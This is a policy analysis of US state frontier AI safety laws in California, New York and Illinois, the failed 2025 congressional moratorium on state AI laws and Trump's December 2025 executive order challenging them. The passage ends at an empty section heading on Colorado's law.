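The final text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. They must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers pay for its work and must file a statement naming their main owners, renewed every two years. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

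Gounardes called the act the strongest law in the country. That was fair with respect to its reporting deadline and oversight office, but the act has no whistleblower protections, and the final text dropped the original's most important clause, a ban on releasing dangerous models. The attorney general can act only if a company fails to publish or report required information, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework.

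The revenue test was another substantial loss. A start-up can raise billions of dollars to train advanced models while selling very little. City & State New York notes that the original test would also have covered Chinese developers with lower revenues.

### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois started from the same template but restored the audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape the bill and cited companies' own disclosures as evidence for regulation. He told legislators that three leading developers had found in their safety evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon, Capitol News Illinois reported.

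Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its publication and framework duties, where it has departed from them, and how well its internal controls work. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

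OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, amendments negotiated with Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans delayed the act's start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that it creates no civil liability to private parties.

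TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection is partly right, because auditors have to judge what counts as substantial compliance, and frontier AI has no established auditing profession to guide them. But they mainly check whether a company did what it promised, which is less subjective than deciding whether a model is safe. Virginia has moved more cautiously, with a 2026 law that orders a study of independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

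All three laws use the same thresholds for computation and revenue and the same 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. They differ mainly in these respects:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for other incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
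| Ownership filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing in 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |

### Which models cross the threshold

All three laws define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, so which models they cover depends on how developers build them. A common rule of thumb estimates this computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from. The factor of six arises because, for each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust that parameter.

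Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

The model falls 10% short of the threshold. If it were trained on 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 operations, and the laws would cover it. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count, so the original model would exceed the threshold if these stages took more than 10^25 operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 100 billion per token, the original estimate would drop to 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

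In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough and "most" implies that some were. But the main duties apply model by model. When a covered company releases a model below the threshold, the laws don't require it to publish a transparency report or to report incidents involving that model to the state. The company may still publish the information, but the laws were meant to replace this kind of voluntary disclosure. A rival that matched the best models without ever training a model above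 10^26 operations would have no duties under these laws.

California's whistleblower provisions are a partial exception. They refer to foundation models of any size, so an employee of a covered developer can report a catastrophic danger from a smaller model. The Illinois provisions refer only to frontier models.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, yet SB 53 kept the same threshold. The original RAISE Act partly addressed this problem by also covering smaller models trained on a frontier model's output if the computation cost more than $5 million, but the rewrite removed that clause.

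California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. CSIS points out that European Union officials can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Such a power would suit models like those Kaplan described, but it would make it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law applied to them. A fixed number was supposed to provide that certainty, but outsiders whose estimates of computation are wrong can't use it to check who is covered.

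### Early compliance and thin frameworks

Of the three states, only California had the main duties of its law in force during 2026. The largest developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 allowed the state to penalise them for breaking their own commitments.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied. It conceded that the wording, which it had written itself, was ambiguous.

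Critics complain that a thin framework can satisfy SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the law sets no particular standards and requires companies only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that makes few precise promises is therefore less likely to break one. Companies can also weaken an existing promise if they publish the change and a justification.

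Annual audits would catch a company that ignored its framework. Neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that companies follow theirs, according to the law firm Akerman. Audits would do little about a weak framework, however. Wisor said at the Illinois signing that a company might do everything it had promised, and have an auditor confirm it, while the model was "still a risky thing to have out in the world." He wanted outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it was ready for release.

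Publication still has some value without such judgements. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a violation only because the framework was public and binding, and reporters or legislators can compare one company's promises with another's. But this holds developers to commitments they chose, and only indirectly pressures them to make better ones.

Less is known about incidents because developers' reports of them are exempt from public records requests. California's first required summary, which will omit the companies' names, is not due until 2027.

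### Utah and the limits of Republican support

Some Republican legislators supported these laws. Two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, co-sponsored the original RAISE Act in the New York Senate. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. In Michigan, Republican Sarah Lightner introduced a frontier AI bill with mandatory audits, although CSIS judged in mid-2026 that it was not close to approval.

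In Utah, where Republicans control the state government, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286 for the 2026 session. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would have protected whistleblowers. Because it covered children, it appealed to people concerned about more than catastrophic risk, much as the states' separate chatbot laws had.

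In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was categorically opposed to the bill, which it called "unfixable." The bill did not become law, though the letter may not have been decisive, since many bills die in Utah's 45-day session. But the letter made it politically riskier to vote for the bill. There was no equivalent pressure in Illinois, where a Democratic governor could use his signature to criticise Trump. By calling the bill "unfixable," the White House also left Fiefia little room to negotiate as Wiener and Gounardes had, each giving up provisions until the person who could stop the bill accepted it.

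The safety groups' state strategy has therefore produced binding rules only where Democrats govern. Republican votes in those states show that the subject can attract both parties, but not that a Republican legislature will pass a frontier AI law against a Republican president's wishes.

### Do differing state rules burden developers?

Opponents of state AI laws argue that companies cannot reasonably follow up to 50 sets of rules for a product they offer nationwide. They say that compliance takes lawyers and engineers away from other work, and that one state with demanding rules can in effect set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described New York's act as "another unique state standard" in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

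The three statutes differ little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three use the same core template, and their lists of topics for a safety framework are nearly identical. A company can write one framework detailed enough for New York and use it in the other states. If it sends every incident report within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day limit. The revenue threshold limits the heavier duties to companies that can afford them. California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from adding rules on frontier models, so developers won't face different local rules within those states.

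OpenAI accepted much of this reasoning. It still preferred federal rules but supported the Illinois bill as part of a common state approach that could become a national standard in practice. OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism," according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

CSIS argues instead that states are useful places to try out policy. Stronger ideas such as SB 1047's shutdown requirement failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law, and Congress can learn from both. A bipartisan federal draft in 2026 did copy much of the state template. But the main provisions have had little time to work, which weakens the argument. Legislators in New York and Illinois copied California's text before anyone could measure whether it made models safer, so its spread is better evidence of what politicians and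 companies will accept than of whether it works.

The patchwork objection is stronger as a warning about the future. Illinois has added audits, New York's new office can demand further reports, and each state has its own filing and enforcement agency. If 20 more states each added one provision, the total burden could become serious even if each one were reasonable. The objection also applies more strongly to state AI laws in general, which are far more numerous and cover subjects from hiring to chatbots, than to the three frontier laws.

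Safety groups face a trade-off between uniform state laws and stronger ones. Similar laws weaken the objection that states are creating a patchwork of rules, but Hochul aligned the RAISE Act with California's SB 53 by removing most of what had made the New York bill stronger. Bores insisted that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety," and Illinois went beyond it by adding audits, but each such improvement gives opponents another difference to cite.

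The three state laws allow federal standards to replace at least some of their requirements. California and New York can let developers satisfy their incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois offers a broader exemption, but only if the federal standard also requires comparable independent audits. These clauses would reduce duplication if the federal government adopted its own rules, but they would not protect the state laws from a federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

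## The 2025 attempts in Congress to block state AI laws

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The first attempt, a ten-year moratorium, began in May, when no state had a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. If Congress had passed it in its original form, California and New York could still have adopted SB 53 and the RAISE Act later that year, but they could not have enforced them until 2035.

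The idea of pausing state AI laws came from Adam Thierer of R Street, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. That December, a bipartisan House task force suggested combining preemption with a strong federal standard. In their comments on Trump's planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Google wanted a national framework for frontier models in their place, and OpenAI wanted a voluntary one. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-chaired the task force, told a conference in February 2025, "We can't preempt something with nothing." By June he was a leading House supporter of a moratorium that would have blocked state laws without setting a federal standard.

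### What the House passed

On 11 May, Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published the first text of a 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. It was part of the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's package of tax and spending changes. Luz Rivas, a Democrat, tried to remove it in the Rules Committee but failed. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

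Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the House text. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban would have covered both existing and new laws. The text defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision.

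States could still have enforced laws whose main purpose and effect was to help people adopt AI, general laws that treated AI like other technology doing a comparable job, and any provision that carried a criminal penalty. For example, they could probably have enforced a ban on discrimination in hiring by any method, but not a rule written specifically for hiring software.

In a report for ARI, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) estimated which state laws the moratorium would void. It would probably have voided an Illinois law on AI in employment and a Utah law requiring companies to disclose their use of chatbots. Texas's general data privacy law was a borderline case, because it lets people opt out of automated profiling. Laws on a state government's own use of AI were mostly safe, since they did not regulate interstate commerce. Haykel also expected the moratorium to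 block frontier AI laws like the RAISE Act. The criminal exemption would not have protected them, because New York and California rely on civil fines.

### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

The sponsors chose the budget bill because it could pass the Senate with a simple majority under budget reconciliation, a special procedure for taxes and spending. Most other bills need 60 votes there, and Republicans had 53 seats.

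The Byrd rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if they don't affect the budget, or if their effect on it is merely incidental to a policy aim. Any senator can object to a provision on these grounds. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, a non-partisan official. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

The House text looked unlikely to pass this test. It accompanied a $500 million appropriation for modernising the Commerce Department's computer systems, but it bound every state regardless of how anyone spent that money. On 5 June, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a new version that required states to stop enforcing AI laws to qualify for grants from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. Congress may attach conditions to its spending, so the moratorium could now count as a grant condition and therefore as part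 of the budget.

Many people in Washington, including Vice President Vance, expected the parliamentarian to reject this too. She accepted it on 21 June, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported. The approved text called the moratorium a "temporary pause".

The two sides then disputed how much money was at stake. Cruz's office said the condition applied only to $500 million in new grants. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text also put the programme's existing $42 billion at risk. In a memo of 26 June, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) agreed with Cantwell's reading. They also found that companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its AI laws. That was a problem under the Byrd rule because a private company's right to sue is hard to describe as a term of a grant between the federal government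 and a state.

The parliamentarian reopened her decision the same day, and Cruz's side changed the text again. Under the new version, a state would risk its share of the existing money only if it accepted some of the new money. The existing fund was $42.45 billion and the new one was $500 million, so if both were divided in the same proportions, a state would risk about $85 for every new dollar it accepted.

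Each change that made the moratorium look more like a budget measure also made it easier for states to refuse. Refusing was easiest for the states that the moratorium's supporters complained about most. Obsolete compares Montana and New York, which were due similar amounts from the existing fund. Montana's share equaled 22% of its state budget, while New York's equaled 0.3%. The pressure to accept would have fallen mainly on rural, Republican states that regulated AI less.

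### The argument for a single national rule

Supporters of the moratorium objected to a patchwork of state rules. Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing that it was hard to imagine OpenAI complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Obernolte argued that small companies would suffer most, since large ones can afford the lawyers. At a House hearing, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the moratorium would let American companies develop technology for the military and critical industries without interference from "anti-innovation politicians", according to the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that the moratorium would stop states such as California and New York from handing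 the country's future to China.

Haykel granted much of this, accepting that preemption could in principle prevent fragmented rules, lower compliance costs and help American companies compete abroad. ARI objected that this version removed state protections without replacing them. In the New York Times, Anthropic's Dario Amodei similarly sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

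Other critics questioned how serious the patchwork of state laws was. Obsolete's reporter asked the moratorium's supporters for examples of state AI laws that contradicted each other. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that backed the moratorium, pointed to 57 definitions of AI in state legislation, but gave no example of a company having to break one state's law to obey another's. The lack of an example weakens the patchwork argument but doesn't refute it, because following the strictest rule everywhere still costs money and a company has to work out which definitions apply to it.

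Obsolete answers the China argument similarly, noting that China regulates AI far more strictly than the United States and has still been catching up. This is a fair reply to the claim that regulation would make the United States lose the AI race to China. It is a weaker reply to the claim that differing state laws would do so, because China's central government can set rules for the whole country.

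One disagreement was about timing. Congress can override a state law at any time, and the moratorium would have applied even to laws already in force. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post on LessWrong, therefore asks why Congress could not wait until a state law caused real trouble. Obernolte said that states that had passed privacy laws became attached to them, and that their resistance helped to stop Congress from passing a national one. He argued that the same thing would happen with AI if Congress waited.

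Privacy law is a good precedent for the moratorium's supporters, but opponents could use it too. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, argues that technology companies had often fought the federal privacy bills that would have given them a single standard. She also thinks that conflicts between jurisdictions often prompt Congress to act, as they did in the 1990s over the liability of online platforms. If she is right, a ten-year pause on state laws would have removed a reason for Congress to write the federal rules that supporters said they wanted, and the text did not commit Congress to writing any.

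### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most vocal Republican opponent. She wanted to protect child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against copying artists' voices without consent. On Sunday 29 June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses. She accepted partly because she thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act in Cruz's committee, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico.

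A state could enforce an exempted law only if the law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That night Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, explained why the deal would probably not protect the laws that Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act affects AI companies almost exclusively, so its burden on AI is disproportionate nearly by design. A comma before the condition suggested that it applied to the whole list of exemptions, not only to the last item, common law. Even if a court disagreed, companies could tie up each law in litigation.

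Supporters thought this reading was too pessimistic. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the new language as adding a few examples of the general laws that the moratorium already exempted. But the ELVIS Act was not clearly a general law, which was why Blackburn had wanted it named.

It is hard to see what wording would have satisfied both Blackburn and the industry. An unconditional exemption for child safety would have let states regulate much of AI in the name of child safety, which the industry wanted to prevent. The conditional exemption gave Blackburn little she could defend in Tennessee. Public Citizen and other consumer groups also rejected the compromise.

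Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, less than 24 hours after making it. She joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey on an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had kept supporting it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). After 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.

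### Who moved the votes

State officials had been writing to Congress for weeks. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee statement, *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), lists 40 attorneys general from both parties and 260 state legislators as opponents of the moratorium. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* quoted Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who later introduced HB 286, calling a decade "a lifetime in technology". On 27 June, 17 Republican governors led by Arkansas's Sarah Huckabee Sanders asked congressional leaders to remove the provision, but praised the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of AI dominance. A Republican senator could therefore vote against the moratorium and still claim to support the party and the president.

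Consumer and children's groups made up most of the organised opposition. Demand Progress, which campaigns on technology policy, brought together more than 140 organisations. Parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to lawmakers. One of these parents, Megan Garcia, was suing a chatbot company over her son's suicide.

On the populist right, the podcaster Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis attacked the moratorium as a favour to large technology companies. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, though nobody seems to have checked this figure. He also said he had urged Trump to stay neutral. Trump never spoke publicly about the moratorium in any detail, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), but Cruz said the president had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

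Safety groups played a smaller, more technical role. ARI published its analysis of the threatened state laws, and the Future of Life Institute lobbied through Jason Van Beek, a former aide to the Senate majority leader, John Thune. The Institute for Law & AI, where Arnold and Bullock work, supplied legal analysis of each redraft. Encode helped build the coalition and was the first signatory of a letter to congressional leaders from well over 100 groups. The letter discussed AI companions, deepfakes and recommendation algorithms but did not mention catastrophic risk.

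The legal analysis is the most likely to have changed the result. Arnold and Bullock published it on Sunday night, advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday, and Blackburn withdrew that evening, later saying that there were "problems with the language". Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) also credits groups that seized on the loophole. But Bannon and Davis were reportedly calling her office on the same Monday. The timing fits both explanations, and Blackburn, who had heard from her own governor and Nashville's music industry, may have needed little more persuasion from either source.

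Transformer concludes that this was more a victory for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety, and that a moratorium confined to laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. The second claim can't be tested, but it is plausible, since Blackburn accepted a five-year ban on frontier safety laws while she thought children and musicians were protected.

### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

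ARI and many others have since cited the vote as proof that the Senate overwhelmingly rejects preemption. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes a different account from Chilson. He said that Blackburn's withdrawal had thrown Republicans into disarray shortly before the final vote on the budget bill, and that their leaders planned a unanimous vote to reunite them and to signal that the tally did not reflect senators' real positions. The vote was not unanimous because Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no.

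Chilson had supported the moratorium, so he had a reason to play down its defeat. But his account explains why Cruz voted to strike his own proposal, which the plain reading of the vote does not.

The real margin was probably very small. If all 47 members of the Democratic side voted to strike, they needed four Republicans to reach 51. Collins co-sponsored the amendment, and three other Republicans, Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, had reportedly signed a letter against the moratorium. If Blackburn had kept to the deal and nobody else had moved, the vote would have been 50–50 and the amendment would have failed on the tie. Two more Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had expressed concerns, so there may have been a vote or two to spare. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, also thinks it failed because of how Cruz's team drafted it to fit the reconciliation rules, not because nearly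 all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws.

### The defence bill

After the vote, Kohler (2025) wrote in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* that supporters of preemption would need either another reconciliation bill or a bipartisan compromise. In November, House majority leader Steve Scalise pursued a third option, which was to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Trump called for federal action the day after the plan became public, and David Sacks supported it from the White House.

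The defence bill was not subject to the Byrd rule, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it without Democrats. The attempt also came late, after the House and Senate had each passed a version of the bill. Neither version contained preemption, as ARI pointed out in MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, so negotiators would have had to add a provision that neither chamber had approved.

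Because Scalise never published a text, opponents could describe the proposal as a return of the ten-year moratorium, and supporters could not point to any exemptions in reply. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress on 25 November, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, formally opposed any such language in the bill. Hawley, Sanders and the Georgia congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene objected again from the right.

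On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure (Insurance Journal, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Republicans were still divided about what they wanted instead. Semafor reported that Cynthia Lummis, a Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, favoured a minimum federal standard that states could exceed. This would not have given the industry the single national rule it wanted.

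### How a few opponents could win twice

Supporters attached preemption to bills that Congress had to pass so that members would accept it as part of a larger package. This also let opponents threaten the whole package. The House had passed the budget bill by one vote, and Greene said that she would vote against it if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium. It is doubtful that she would have resisted pressure from Trump, but Republican leaders wanted to finish the bill by 4 July and had little time to persuade her. They also cared much more about the tax cuts than about AI. In December they faced the same choice with the defence bill, and again gave up the AI provision to protect the rest.

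The rush also led to poor drafting. The moratorium changed at least four times in seven weeks, and each version raised new questions about whose money or laws were at risk. Opposing groups with good lawyers could answer those questions within hours, while supporters were still explaining the previous text. A standalone bill with months of hearings would give opponents fewer drafting flaws to attack.

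A music lobbyist, a Republican governor and someone worried about engineered pandemics could all ask senators to delete the same provision without agreeing on why. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* warns that to pass a good bill, supporters have to agree on what it should do and defend their reasons openly. The 2025 coalition had no shared position on frontier models, so a future preemption bill that left child safety and artists' rights to the states could divide it.

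Scalise said in December that Republicans were looking for other places to put the measure. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws nine days later, without waiting for them.

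## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

Congress declined twice in 2025 to block state AI laws, so Trump used his existing powers to challenge them. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to sue states, attach conditions to the grants they give states, and look for existing federal law that might override state rules. The order does not repeal or suspend any state law, and the White House is again asking Congress for a national standard.

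In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump argues that 50 sets of state rules are hardest on start-ups, that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. He singles out only Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination. He does not mention California's SB 53 or catastrophic risk.

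### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

The order cannot override state law because it is only a president's instruction to his own officials. Only the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and agency regulations authorised by Congress can do that. State attorneys general do not work for the president and can keep enforcing their laws, and a company facing a fine in California could not cite the order as a defence. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticised news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked state AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, made the same point in an op-ed four days after the signing.

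Each part of the order therefore needs legal authority from somewhere else, and its opponents have mostly attacked that authority.

### The litigation task force

The attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) makes its only job challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy, and draws its members from parts of the department including the solicitor general's office and the Civil Division. The memo repeats the order's two specific grounds for a challenge, which are that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also allows a challenge to any law that is "otherwise unlawful."

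Both specific grounds are difficult to use against frontier safety laws. The commerce argument relies on a doctrine that limits state interference with national trade even where Congress has not legislated. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the animals. The justices refused to strike down a state law merely because it changed how businesses operated elsewhere. The preemption argument needs a federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, and the administration had little to cite after removing federal rules, including the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for frontier developers, which it had abandoned.

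### The list of objectionable laws

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment.

The disclosure category could reach the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which mostly require developers to publish and report information. The theory is that a state may not compel a company to speak. Courts usually give states more room to require plain facts about a company's own products, but in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably gone too far by making social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its opinion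 about catastrophic risk is closer to that kind of speech than to a list of ingredients. Commerce cannot settle the question, because only a court can declare a state law unconstitutional.

Commerce missed the deadline and had still not published the list in late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). It apparently had not done so by late November either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviews the year's main federal moves against state AI laws, including the order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but does not mention a Commerce list. The delay has held up other parts of the order, because the list is supposed to determine which states lose broadband money and when the communications regulator must act.

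### Conditions on broadband grants

Like Ted Cruz's version of the moratorium, Trump's order uses the BEAD broadband programme to pressure states, but without a new act of Congress. States' plans for building networks came in far below budget, which left about $21 billion in "non-deployment" funds, according to S&P Global. The order makes states with listed AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also directs agencies to consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

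Conditions on federal grants to states must be clear, related to the grant's purpose, and not so severe that states have no real choice. An agency also needs authority from Congress to add its own conditions. An article on longform.social calls the connection to broadband the most interesting legal question. To establish that connection, the order requires the Commerce Department to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband networks and the growth of AI applications that use them. The link is thin, because whether California requires OpenAI to publish a safety framework has little bearing on a rural household's internet connection.

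The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, also missed the March deadline. Its head, Arielle Roth, said it needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In June she promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September the agency assigned part of the money to a new bidding round but left other uses for a later update (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of the money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

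The delay has therefore affected states whether or not they regulate AI, which makes it a poor way to punish those that do. Neenan (2026) reports in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that some groups urged California to turn down $1.4 billion because they feared the conditions attached to the money would preempt state regulations. That dispute was about broadband rules, not state AI laws.

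### The communications and trade commissions

The order asks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Of the order's provisions, this one could affect the frontier safety laws most directly, because a weak federal standard could replace their reporting requirements. The FCC's 90-day deadline to open a proceeding starts only when Commerce publishes its list. The commission would also have to show that its authority over wire and radio communications extends to AI models. Twenty-four state attorneys general wrote to the FCC opposing preemption eight days after Trump signed the order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

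The order also directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement on state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. Under the order's theory, such laws would compel deception and therefore conflict with the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed statement applying this theory to laws like Colorado's. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

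EPIC replied in formal comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In a policy statement, an agency tells the public how it reads a statute, and a judge may find that reading persuasive or ignore it. The theory is also strained, because a lender that changes a scoring model to stop rejecting applicants because of their race has not obviously deceived anyone. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that by July Colorado had already repealed the act that the FTC used as its example. The theory does little to threaten laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks, since those laws do not normally require them to change a model's answers.

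### The legislative recommendation

Section 8 directed David Sacks and Michael Kratsios to draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its legal basis is the soundest in the order, because Congress can preempt state law. The drafters could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Frontier safety was not on this list, though the drafters could add other exemptions. Child safety had been one of Marsha Blackburn's main objections to the moratorium, so it was probably listed first to avoid another revolt.

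These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so section 8 does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one. However, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

The White House published its four-page framework on 20 March 2026. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and asked Congress to protect children, intellectual property and free speech while preempting state laws that did not fit the administration's approach. Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. EPIC called it "light on protection" and objected that it promoted dangerous AI systems. The framework had no legal effect of its own, and members of Congress wrote competing bills from June.

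### The fight over Colorado's law

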